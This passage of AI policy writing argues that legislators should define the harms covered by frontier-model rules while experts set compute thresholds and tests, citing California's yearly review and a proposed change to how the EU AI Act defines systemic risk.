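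A sensible division of responsibility would have legislators choose the harms and how much weight each one gets. Experts would choose the compute threshold and the tests that serve those aims, and would say when the evidence ran out and they had to use their own judgement. California's yearly review roughly follows this division, since it leaves the definition of catastrophic risk to the legislature. This will work only if legislators revisit that definition.

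Hacker and colleagues propose a related change to the AI Act. They accept that legislators may want to limit the strictest duties to the most advanced models, for example to spare small companies or use a regulator's time well. But they want the Act to present this as a practical limit on who has duties, and to stop defining systemic risk as a risk that only the most advanced models can pose. Legislators who left a harmful smaller model outside the rules would then have to defend that as their own decision.
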